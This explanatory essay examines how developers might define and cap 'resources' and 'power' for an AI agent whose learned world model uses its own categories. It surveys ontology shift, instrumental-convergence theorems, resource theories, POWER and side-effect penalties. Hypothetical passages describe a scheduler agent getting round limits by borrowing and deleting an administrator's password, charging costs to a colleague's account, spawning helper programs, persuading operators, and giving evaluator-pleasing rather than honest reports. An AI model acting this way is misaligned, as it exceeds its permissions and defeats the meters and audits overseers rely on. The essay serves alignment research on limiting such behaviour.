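# Defining "resource" and "power" for an AI that learns its own world model

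## The problem of limiting resources in an AI's own terms

Developers of AI systems may want to cap what a system acquires or uses, such as computing time, money or access to other machines. Setting such a cap becomes a research problem when the system learns its own description of the world, because that description may contain nothing that corresponds to the capped items. The developer then has to define "resource" and "power" (the ability to bring about many different outcomes) for an agent whose categories no person chose.

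Suppose a developer builds an agent to schedule a laboratory's computing jobs and limits it to 100 processor-hours and 1,000 dollars. From months of records, the agent has learned to predict how many jobs will finish by morning. Its predictions depend on an internal quantity that no human asked for or named, but that engineers might label "queue credit". This quantity rises when the laboratory's machines are free, when the agent has bought time from an outside provider, and when the operators move its jobs up the queue. The agent's model does not represent processor-hours and dollars as separate quantities, so the developer's limit and the agent's plans are in different units.

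### World models, ontologies and latent variables

A learned world model is the internal model that an AI acquires in training and uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to cover video predictors, language models and the planning models used in robotics. Under that definition, a world model needs to capture only the aspects of its surroundings that help with understanding, prediction or decisions. The scheduler's world model takes the list of waiting jobs, the load on the machines and a possible action, such as buying ten hours of outside time, and outputs a forecast of finished jobs.

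A developer seems unlikely to avoid the difficulty by building a capable agent without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent which performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that the agent's choices encode that model. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, agents that choose their actions partly at random, and less general agents. Neither result implies that the agent represents its predictions in terms a person would recognise.

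That vocabulary is the model's ontology, the set of things, properties and states it uses to describe the world. The developer's ontology for the laboratory contains machines, hours, dollars and colleagues, while the scheduler's contains queue credit. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) observes that a programmer who writes a goal by hand, assigning values directly to states, must understand the ontology. Programmers can usually understand an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one that an agent learned from experience.

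Queue credit is also a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. The agent infers it from the load figures and the job list. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word "latent" to parts of the world, and makes it relative to an observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. In the laboratory, spending could be latent for the agent but visible to the developer if the provider sends its invoices to the finance office. Queue credit is hidden from the developer, although the agent uses it in every forecast.

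Queue credit is fictitious, but models of this kind exist. The best-known early example is MuZero, a game-playing program built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It has three learned parts. The first turns past observations, such as the positions on a Go board, into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third uses a hidden state to predict which moves are promising and how the game is likely to end. Training adjusts all three together to make the predicted rewards, moves and outcomes accurate. The hidden state doesn't have to meet any other requirement, and it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had been given the rules,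 at Go, chess and shogi. It also outperformed the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games. A model can evidently plan very well with internal states whose meaning its designers didn't specify.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes a partial remedy, a decoder trained to reconstruct the game screen from the hidden state. The decoder shows roughly what the program predicts, but it does not label anything in the picture, so someone still has to decide which part of the screen is the resource.

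### Why a learned quantity may not translate

Two ontologies can differ in more than their names for things. Zhu notes that a learned internal state need not match the actual state of the environment one to one, which matters when setting a budget. As an invented example for the scheduler, suppose each job takes two processor-hours and the outside provider charges 20 dollars an hour. In one situation, the agent has reserved 80 hours on the laboratory's own machines and bought nothing. In another, it has reserved 20 hours and bought 60 more for 1,200 dollars. In both, 40 jobs will finish by morning and queue credit is 40. No formula can convert queue credit back into dollars, since it would have to return both 0 and 1,200 for the same value. Capping queue credit doesn't work either, because any cap that allows the first situation also allows the second, which breaks the dollar limit.

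Ordinary training could produce such a model. If the laboratory pays the provider's bill and today's spending has no effect on tomorrow's jobs, tracking dollars doesn't improve the forecast. Zhu calls an internal state "control sufficient" when an agent using it can do its task as well as an agent using the whole history of observations. If the reward depends only on finished jobs, the scheduler's internal state could be control sufficient without including spending.

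How often this happens is a separate question. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that two models can make identical predictions about everything observable while their latent variables differ completely, but they also list evidence that concepts tend to converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, trained networks contain a lot of interpretable structure, and researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks. A real scheduler might well contain something close to processor-hours, but the developer can't assume so without checking, because this evidence concerns concepts in general and not the specific quantity being budgeted.

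Even a good match may not last, because the model's ontology can change. An ontology shift is such a change, through further learning or replacement, after someone has stated a goal or limit in the old ontology. Suppose the developer gives up on dollars and writes the rule "keep queue credit below 50", and the laboratory then retrains the model on another year of records. The new model forecasts better using two different quantities, one for how long jobs can wait and one for how much work other machines will take over. It no longer represents queue credit, so the rule has nothing to compare with 50. De Blanc's own example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces its classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the agent has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

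People seem to cope with such changes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that this is because what humans value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world, at the level of tables and chairs, and so survives even radical changes in physics. A limit in processor-hours would also survive a new theory of semiconductors. However, the scheduler's retraining changes the high-level description itself, and the paper offers no account of that case.

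### Why set such a limit

More resources help with almost any goal, and researchers have also stated this claim mathematically. Extra machines and money would help an agent that wants finished jobs, as well as one with quite different aims. A cap on resources therefore appeals to a developer who is unsure what aims training has produced. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it hands that subgoal to a subordinate agent that pursues only money, the subordinate may propose plans that bring in more money but ruin the larger goal.

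Some researchers also want safety measures that work without a human model, which is the AI's internal representation of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that human models make manipulation of people easier and independent audits harder. They list impact measures, which penalise an agent's side effects, among the approaches that do not rely on human models. But they concede that impact measures make most sense for agents acting in the real world, which are likely to need human models anyway.

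### Four tasks in one phrase

"Limit its resources" sounds like one instruction. It contains four tasks:

1. define the quantity;
2. find it in the model;
3. keep hold of it when the model changes; and
4. check that the agent stays within the limit.

Even when the limits are round numbers, the developer has to decide whether a machine hour borrowed from a colleague counts, whether a reserved but idle processor counts, and whether a dollar is spent when the agent places the order or when the invoice arrives. Suppose the developer decides to count every hour on any machine the agent reserves, and every dollar from the moment of the order. This definition is complete, but it doesn't help the developer find either quantity in a world model that contains only queue credit.

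Locating a resource in an AI's world model does not fix a poor definition of it. Engineers might find a part of the model that tracks almost perfectly the hours in use on the laboratory's own machines, and adopt that part as the definition because they can read it. An agent that bought all its machine time from an outside provider would then never reach the limit.

Even if a developer defines a resource correctly and can read it reliably from a model, retraining can make the reading wrong. The same part of the new model will still produce numbers, but they may no longer track processor-hours, and the developer couldn't tell this from the numbers alone. A developer could also have a perfect procedure for carrying a quantity from an old model into a new one but apply it to the wrong quantity, which would preserve the mistake in the new model.

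An agent can break a rule even if the rule refers to the right quantity before and after retraining, so compliance has to be checked separately. Asking the agent for its total is a weak check. Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answer that its evaluators would accept as true. That answer matches the honest one as long as the evaluators' records are accurate, but the two can differ once the agent has used a machine that the records omit.

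An outside meter counts something the AI uses or holds without requiring access to its internal state. The cluster's accounting log, which counts processor-hours, and the bank statement, which counts dollars, are both outside meters. The laboratory could also check these counts accurately without having established that processor-hours and dollars are the right things to count.

### Limits from within and limits from outside

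How many of these tasks a developer faces depends on who applies the limit. An agent can apply a limit to itself as part of planning. Zhu describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent uses its world model to predict the results of several possible sequences of actions, compares those results with its goal, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. A budget would be a test that rejects any sequence whose predicted cost exceeds 1,000 dollars. The test has to compute dollars from what the forecast contains, so it cannot run if the forecast contains only queue credit, and a limit of this kind must therefore be stated in the agent's ontology.

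The developer can enlarge that ontology. MuZero's designers trained it to predict the reward, and the laboratory could train the scheduler to predict the provider's bill if someone gives it the invoices. The limit would then refer to a signal the agent receives. de Blanc points out that the set of an agent's possible inputs is a fixed part of its ontology, so a goal defined on inputs is unaffected by ontology shift. He still finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what happens in the world, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. For example, the scheduler could keep its own bill under 1,000 dollars by charging an order to a colleague's account.

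The laboratory can instead impose the limit on the agent. The cluster's software blocks any job that would take the total past 100 processor-hours, and the bank declines any payment that would take it past 1,000 dollars. Neither limit depends on the agent's ontology, so retraining the model leaves both in place. This is the reasoning behind containment, another approach on Kumar and Garrabrant's list, whereas an impact measure is normally part of how the agent scores its own plans. The developer still has to do two of the four tasks, defining and checking.

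The drawback is that an outside limit acts only at the point of use and only on what it counts. The agent treats a refused job as another fact about the laboratory, much like a machine that is down for repair, and a good planner will look for another way to get jobs finished. It could, for example, persuade the operators to move its jobs up the queue. This would raise its queue credit without using extra processor-hours or dollars, so neither meter would change. The developer may or may not want to call a place in the queue a resource, and can't decide that from the accounting log or the bank statement.

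## What makes something a resource

A developer can define "resource" by listing items, by choosing a physical unit, or by counting whatever lets an agent act. The choice determines whether some ordinary things, such as a place in a queue, count as resources.

### Lists

A list of resources might contain money, processor-hours, electricity and storage. Its advantage is that people can check it. Two auditors with the same accounting log will agree on how many processor-hours the agent used, without needing a theory of what the agent wants.

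A list, however, contains only the uses its writers knew about. The economist Erich Zimmermann made this point about minerals in *World Resources and Industries* (1933, revised in 1951), which he summarized as "resources are not, they become". *Resourceship* (Bradley, 2007) collects the main passages. For Zimmermann, the word "resource" refers to a function that a substance can perform, such as satisfying a want, and not to the substance. A substance is only "neutral stuff" until someone has both the want and the ability to use it. Petroleum was a useless black liquid until people built machines that ran on it.

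Bradley strongly supports this view and takes it further than Zimmermann did, arguing that the supply of minerals has no knowable economic limit. The functional definition doesn't need that claim. *Resourcification* (Corvellec, Hultman and colleagues, 2021) starts from the opposite worry, that societies are using too much, and also credits Zimmermann with the shift from "being" to "becoming". One of its examples is "genetic resources", which before the 2010s meant the visible traits of domestic plants and animals. New gene-editing methods then turned individual genes into resources, although the genes had been there all along.

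Corvellec and colleagues note that a thing can also stop being a resource when the conditions around it change. Hill (1990), in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth*, adds a category of "resistances", things that interfere with what people want, and argues that new technology can turn a resistance into a resource. A list of resources would therefore need additions and deletions as technology changes, and some additions would be things its writers had earlier regarded as obstacles.

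Zimmermann wrote about people, and held that a universe without them would contain no resources. Applying his account to an AI means replacing human goals and abilities with the agent's, a step he did not take. The result seems reasonable for the scheduler. Suppose the laboratory keeps old results on a disk that nobody reads. If the agent learns to recognise when a new job repeats an old one, it can copy the answer and save two processor-hours. The disk has become a resource because of what the agent learned, so a list of resources written the month before would not include it.

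A list of resources can also include things that don't work as resources in the circumstances. Zimmermann warned against considering a single asset, such as coal, apart from the institutions, policies and other conditions that explain how it works as a resource in a given place. For example, if the outside provider closes the laboratory's account, the scheduler may still have 1,000 dollars on paper but be unable to buy anything with it.

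If a developer added "and anything similar" to the list, that would bring back the functional definition, along with the disagreements between auditors that the list was supposed to prevent. An auditor would have to decide what makes a new item similar, and the obvious answer is that it serves the same function for the agent.

### Energy and matter

A developer could instead avoid human categories by setting the limit in joules or kilograms. This has merit because an agent can't compute, move or build anything without energy, whatever its goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes a similar point about matter, which an agent can turn into computers, space probes or defence systems, all useful for many purposes. A joule is also the same quantity in every culture and under whatever categories an agent might learn. Even a resource that nobody has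 thought of yet will need energy to operate.

An energy limit also puts a ceiling on computation. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that deleting a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) describes a laboratory test of this principle. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this gives:

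1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

One joule can power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ deletions, a limit far too high to restrain a scheduler.

The larger problem appears when the agent acquires something small, such as a 256-bit cryptographic key, a secret number that lets its holder log in to a computer system. One key may open every machine the laboratory owns, but the minimum heat for deleting it is only 256 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, enough to delete about 10²⁵ keys.

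Landauer's figure is the theoretical minimum energy needed to delete the key, not to hold or use it. Real hardware dissipates much more, but even a device a million times less efficient would use less than a trillionth of a joule, so the comparison doesn't depend on the exact number. Measuring more precisely wouldn't help either, because a random string of 256 bits that opens nothing takes the same minimum energy to delete. If the laboratory changes its locks overnight, the key becomes useless without any change in its physical size.

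Someone who favours physical units could reply that the developer should also count the electricity used by the machines the key gives access to. That is a sensible rule, but it is no longer purely physical, because the developer has to know which machines those are and decide that electricity used by somebody else's machine counts against the agent. Energy limits seem most useful for restraining what an agent does with hardware the developer has already identified.

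### Computation, whose worth changes

Processor-hours and arithmetic operations (which engineers count as floating-point operations) are closer than joules to what a computing agent needs, and both are easy to define. However, the same amount of computation achieves more as programs improve, so a fixed limit restricts the agent less every year.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019.

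For language models and other recent systems, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a much faster change. They combined scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from using more computation, and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within a family, because models in a family share the same method and data. The estimate of the yearly rise in b comes from the most capable models over time. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

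The spread around this central figure is wide. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA language models, with four models in each. The last column of the table compounds the yearly figure over two years.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in computation needed (95% interval) | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 25 times |
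| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 16 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 400 times |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best training methods rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale, which they didn't have the data to test.

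On the central estimates, if a developer held training computation constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year. The most capable models have been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so holding computation constant would remove a little less than half of the growth.

A limit set in dollars goes out of date even faster, because hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, and uses an older estimate that better methods triple what the same computation can do each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that a dollar buys almost four times as much each year.

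All these figures concern training, whereas the scheduler uses its processor-hours for running jobs. Its own drift would depend on how quickly the programs behind those jobs improve. In principle, the developer could correct for this drift by lowering the limit each year, but it would be hard to decide by how much. After two years, the developer could use the table to justify dividing the limit by 16 or by 400. Dividing by 16 may leave the limit far too loose, while dividing by 400 could make the scheduler useless.

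### Whatever enables action

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a definition much closer to Zimmermann's. In their model, a resource is something that makes actions available. They wanted to put into mathematical form an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that agents with almost any goal have a reason to gather resources. Their model works as follows:

1. The universe consists of separate regions, and each region is in one state at a time.
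2. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. The action and the region's current state determine its next state.
3. The agent holds some of the items in a resource set, R. It can assign these items to regions, but can't assign the same item to two regions at once.
4. The items assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. The agent always has one action, called HALT, that needs no resources.
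5. After each action, a resource transition rule gives the items that the agent gets back from that region. Items it did not assign stay in its pool.
6. The agent gives each region's final state a value, adds up the values, and follows a plan with the highest possible total.

In the laboratory, for example, the provider could be a region. Assigning 200 dollars to it makes the action "buy ten hours" available, and the transition rule takes away the dollars and returns ten processor-hours. The set R can also contain less tangible things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent a technology as an item the agent must hold before it can convert some resources into others.

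Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent "indifferent" to a region if the region's final state makes no difference to the agent's total utility. Their theorems address whether such an agent will leave the region alone. A null action yields no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that never loses any of the resources assigned to it and at some point yields new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy that went into them. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

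Lemma 1 starts with a plan that takes only null actions in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose that region also has a cheap lunch that uses only items the plan leaves spare. The agent can add the cheap lunch without lowering its total utility, because its actions elsewhere stay the same, its pool is never smaller than before, and the region's final state doesn't matter to it. Theorem 1 follows because if the original plan was optimal, the plan with the cheap lunch is too, so at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.

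This shows only that the agent might interfere, but Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it must. If a cheap lunch in the region yields resources that let the agent achieve a higher total elsewhere than it could without taking anything from the region, every optimal plan includes an action in the region that yields new resources. By Theorem 3, the same conclusion holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided the extra resources raise the total elsewhere by more than the largest difference the region's own state could make.

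Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently changes the cell to X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, with a weight for each region.

In a small version of this, region H contains 0, 1, 1, 0 and has weight zero, while region G contains four 0s and has weight one. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it must burn two cells in G to change the other two, for a total of 2. If it burns all four cells in H, it can change every cell in G, for a total of 4. The best plan therefore burns all of H, including the 1s, even though the contents of H don't affect the total.

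If the agent cares a little about H, with a weight of 0.4 for each 1, H's state could be worth at most 1.6. Using H's energy in G adds 2, so Theorem 3 applies and burning all of H is still the best plan. At a weight of 0.6, the theorem's condition fails because H could be worth 2.4. The agent now keeps the two 1s in H, but it still burns the two 0s and one cell in G, which provides enough energy for three 1s in G and brings the total value to 4.2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that in the Bit Universe, any optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in a region to which the agent gives a positive weight.

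### What the model takes for granted

The proofs are short and correct for the universe they describe. But several of the model's assumptions fail in an ordinary laboratory, so the proofs don't justify using the model to define a developer's limit.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are "never detrimental", since they can only add to the agent's freedom of action. This is true in their model because the agent can leave any item unassigned without penalty. But a scheduler that reserves 500 processors may alarm the operators, who then suspend its account, leaving it able to do less than if it had reserved fewer.

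The model also assumes that regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge is not entirely realistic. Jobs on one machine can slow down the network that every other machine uses, whether or not the agent gains resources from them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that the agent stands outside its universe. This makes computing power awkward to model, since an AI is itself a running computation. They suggest a workaround in which the agent can act only every hundred steps until it acquires certain items, but they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc".

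For a developer, the most important assumption is that somebody supplies R. The modeller writes down the items, the actions each item makes available, and the rules for gaining and losing items. One could use the model to test whether something is a resource by checking whether adding it to the agent's pool makes at least one new action available. But the test needs lists of candidates and actions, and both depend on how the modeller has divided up the world. For example, the modeller could apply the test to "processor-hours" and "operator goodwill" separately or to "queue credit", which combines them, and the model gives no reason to prefer either division.

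The choice of R also determines how strict a limit is. Suppose the developer tells the scheduler to take only null actions, so that it never ends a step with any new resource. If R contains only dollars and hours, the scheduler can still collect passwords. Under a wider R that includes knowledge, it breaks the rule whenever it learns from a finished job how long similar jobs take. A workable R lies somewhere between these, but the theorems don't help the developer find it.

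### Ordering resources by what they can become

Defining a resource by its function also leaves open how to compare amounts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat the agent's pool of resources as a set, so they can compare two pools when one contains the other, but not a pool of dollars with a pool of hours. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) gives a general way to make such comparisons. Its examples come mostly from physics, where researchers already treat heat, randomness and quantum entanglement as resources.

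The theory starts from a chosen set of free operations, which the agent can carry out as often as it likes without needing any extra resources. Resource a ranks at least as high as resource b if free operations can turn a into b. A resource is free exactly when the agent can make it from nothing using these operations.

This ordering often can't be reduced to one number. Suppose the scheduler can buy hours at 20 dollars each, and that buying hours and giving things up are both free operations in this sense. A bundle of 20 hours and 1,200 dollars ranks above a bundle of 80 hours and no dollars, because the agent can spend the money on 60 more hours. But it can't be ranked against a bundle of 100 hours and no dollars, because the agent can't turn the first bundle into 100 hours or get any dollars from the second.

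In this case, it is enough to measure the dollars held and the hours the agent would have if it spent all its dollars. One bundle can become another exactly when it is at least as large on both measures. Coecke and colleagues prove that some family of measures always captures the ordering completely. But their general proof uses a separate measure for every resource, so it does little to help someone write a short budget.

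Changing the free operations changes the ordering of bundles, even if the hours and dollars in them stay the same. If the provider also lets the agent sell hours back at 20 dollars each, every bundle becomes comparable with every other, and their total dollar value is enough to rank them.

Coecke and colleagues also distinguish resources by whether their quantity matters. Two apples are better than one, but in their simplified example, adding a second, equally good arithmetic expert to a group doesn't make it more proficient. They call a theory "quality-like" if having two of anything is equivalent to having one. In a "quantity-like" theory, which behaves more like volume or mass, they prove that only worthless things can be copied for free. A cryptographic key is easy to copy and far from worthless, so a theory that includes it can't be quantity-like. Ten copies of the key open the same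 door as one, so limiting an AI to one copy wouldn't reduce what it can open.

The theory also allows harmful resources. Coecke and colleagues give the example of nuclear waste, which is not "freely disposable" because getting rid of it takes other resources. This drops the assumption that made every resource harmless in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model.

### Who declares an operation free

In physics, the researcher declares which operations are free, but not arbitrarily. Coecke and colleagues say that a theory is physically interesting only if real constraints on an experimenter limit the free operations to those declared. In the study of entanglement, for instance, two experimenters can do anything within their own laboratories and can talk by ordinary means, but have no channel for sending quantum states. Entanglement is valuable to them because they cannot create it under those conditions.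 In another theory that Coecke and colleagues discuss, the resources are states that are out of balance with surroundings at a given temperature, so a hot object is a resource in a cold room but not in an equally hot one.

The developer of an AI has to make the same declaration with less information. A physicist knows whether a cable connects the two laboratories, but the developer may not know whether the scheduler can persuade an operator to move its jobs up the queue. If it can do so at will, a place in the queue is not a resource for it.

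Small mistakes here can have large effects because doing one free operation after another is also free. Coecke and colleagues describe a case from quantum theory in which a set of free operations leaves room for only one more type of state. Adding any other state makes it possible to approximate every quantum process for free, so nothing counts as a resource. In the laboratory, suppose the developer declares messages to operators free because sending one uses almost no electricity, and the operators grant machine time to anyone who asks. Machine time is then free as well, and the theory would no longer count processor-hours as a resource.

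The developer could instead take the conversions from the agent's own world model, which may include some the developer has never considered. But those conversions are in the agent's terms, and the model may be wrong about them. They also change as the agent learns, as with the disk of old results. So a functional definition covers new kinds of resource that a list leaves out, but the developer can apply it only by finding out what the agent can do.

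### What counts as the agent's own

Even with an agreed definition of a resource, a limit on what an agent holds also needs a definition of "holds". This question doesn't arise in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because each item is either in the agent's pool or not. In the laboratory, what the agent holds depends on whether the developer counts ownership, exclusive control or the ability to use something.

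| Item | Does the agent own it? | Can it keep others from using it? | Can it use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory processors it has reserved but left idle | No | Yes | Yes |
| The laboratory's account with the provider, opened with a shared password | No | No | Yes |
| A colleague's machine, on loan until morning | No | Until morning | Until morning |
| A helper program it has started, with its own allowance of hours | No | Only if the helper follows its instructions | Only through the helper |

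Ownership is the easiest rule to check but the least useful, because the laboratory, the colleague or the provider owns every item in the table, so the scheduler's total would always be zero. A rule based on exclusive control counts the idle processors, which matter because nobody else can run jobs on them, but leaves out the shared account. A rule based on the ability to use something counts both, but also includes many things the developer probably doesn't care about, such as every public website.

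The developer will probably need different rules for different items. Exclusive control suits items such as processors, where one user's use leaves less for others. The ability to use an item seems a better rule for passwords and accounts, because sharing them doesn't make them less useful to the agent. It is harder to choose a rule for the helper program. If its hours don't count, the agent could easily get around the limit by starting a second helper when the first ran out, but if they all count, the scheduler's total could include work it doesn't direct.

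Comparing inventories can also miss a resource that the agent acquires and gives up between them. Coecke and colleagues use the chemist's word "catalyst" for a resource that makes a conversion possible and is still there afterwards. In their example of proficiency, a group can borrow an expert, learn what the expert knows, and return the expert no worse off. A scheduler could similarly borrow an administrator's password at 2 a.m., move its jobs to the front of the queue, and delete its copy a minute later. Inventories at midnight and 6 a.m. would both show no password, although the agent used it to get what it wanted. Borrowed food can't be a catalyst in this way, because eating it uses it up. Coecke and colleagues prove that catalysts are impossible in quantity-like theories if making two things together always amounts to making each separately. Comparing inventories may be good enough for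 fuel or money that the agent spends, but the developer would have to record each use of a password or permission.

An agent can also hold very little but be able to get a lot. Suppose the provider gives 5,000 dollars of credit to any customer who asks. A scheduler that hasn't asked yet has no credit under any of the rules in the table, but it could get 250 more processor-hours by sending one message. To count that credit, a developer has to measure what the agent could reach, as formulas such as POWER and empowerment are meant to do.

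## Measuring power by what an agent could reach

A record of everything the scheduler could do next would include credit it hasn't yet requested, which an inventory would miss. Several formulas measure power by what an agent could do in this sense. They require a description of the world rather than a list of resources, and their results can change a lot depending on how that description divides the world up.

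### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a prominent view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They express this in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent is in one state at a time and its action sets the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The optimal value V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect planner could expect from state s onwards, with each further step into the future multiplied by another discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Their formula is:

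POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over a distribution of goals, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it is in now. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore the reward per step that a perfect planner could get from the next step onwards, averaged over goals that somebody has chosen.

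Suppose the scheduler can choose any one of k end states and then stays there for good. Each goal gives each end state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A perfect planner picks the end state with the highest reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of the k rewards. The probability that all k rewards fall below x is xᵏ, so the expected maximum is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

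POWER depends on how often the agent can occupy each state, not just on how many states it can reach. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay in one state indefinitely but can visit another only on every second step. When γ is 0.9, their formula gives about 0.59, which lies between the values for having no choice and for choosing freely between two states.

The formula also counts unclaimed credit. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards run from 0 to 1. If the scheduler can draw the provider's credit in one step and repay it in another, and γ is 0.99, then having the credit and being able to ask for it differ in POWER by at most 0.01. A developer would want this from a measure of reach, but it also means that POWER is nearly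 the same whether an agent holds something or has easy access to it.

The choice of goals can reverse the result. If every goal in the distribution rewards only a single state that the agent can never leave, that state has the highest possible POWER. But Turner and colleagues prove that when the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, with different states in the same roles, the state with more options has at least as much POWER under most distributions of goals.

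### Changes in what the agent can do

Two related measures score a change instead of a single state. Their designers wanted to discourage side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes both in the same notation. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the current state departs from a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty.

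Relative reachability is their own proposal for d. The reachability of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any plan can achieve, where N is the number of steps to y and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ at 0.9, a state two certain steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is:

d = the average, over all states s, of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

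Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so they gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Averaging over all states instead gives a penalty that rises with the amount of damage.

Because the formula replaces any negative difference with 0, relative reachability in this form limits damage but not acquisition. An agent that takes control of ten more machines receives no penalty provided it can still reach everything it could reach before.

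Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner developed with other colleagues, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals and counts changes in both directions:

d = the average, over the auxiliary goals, of |value of the baseline − value of the current state|

Each value is the most the agent could achieve for that goal. For example, suppose the provider offers the scheduler a one-year contract, the offer expires at midnight, and the developer has chosen three auxiliary goals. The values below are invented.

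| Auxiliary goal | Value if the agent does nothing | Value if it signs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish as many jobs as possible | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Clear out old files | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Save money | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The AUP penalty is (0.4 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Counting only losses would give about 0.07 and leave most of the scheduler's new ability unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues note that the choice to count gains as well as losses is separate from the rest of the design, so a developer could also count gains in relative reachability. They also show that AUP generalises relative reachability under certain conditions, with one auxiliary goal for each state.

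In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds. He hopes that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

Both penalties need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that obvious choices can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people cause. In their sushi restaurant example, the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt before it reaches a hungry customer, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward, then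 puts the vase back to be broken because the vase would have broken without the agent.

Their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and follows both cases into the future to catch delayed effects. This avoids both problems in their tests. But it penalizes each change only once, which is a weakness when the goal is to limit resources. Processors that the scheduler reserved yesterday are part of today's baseline, so the penalty discourages acquiring more but does not cap the total. The developer must also decide what "doing nothing" means for a scheduler whose reservations renew automatically.

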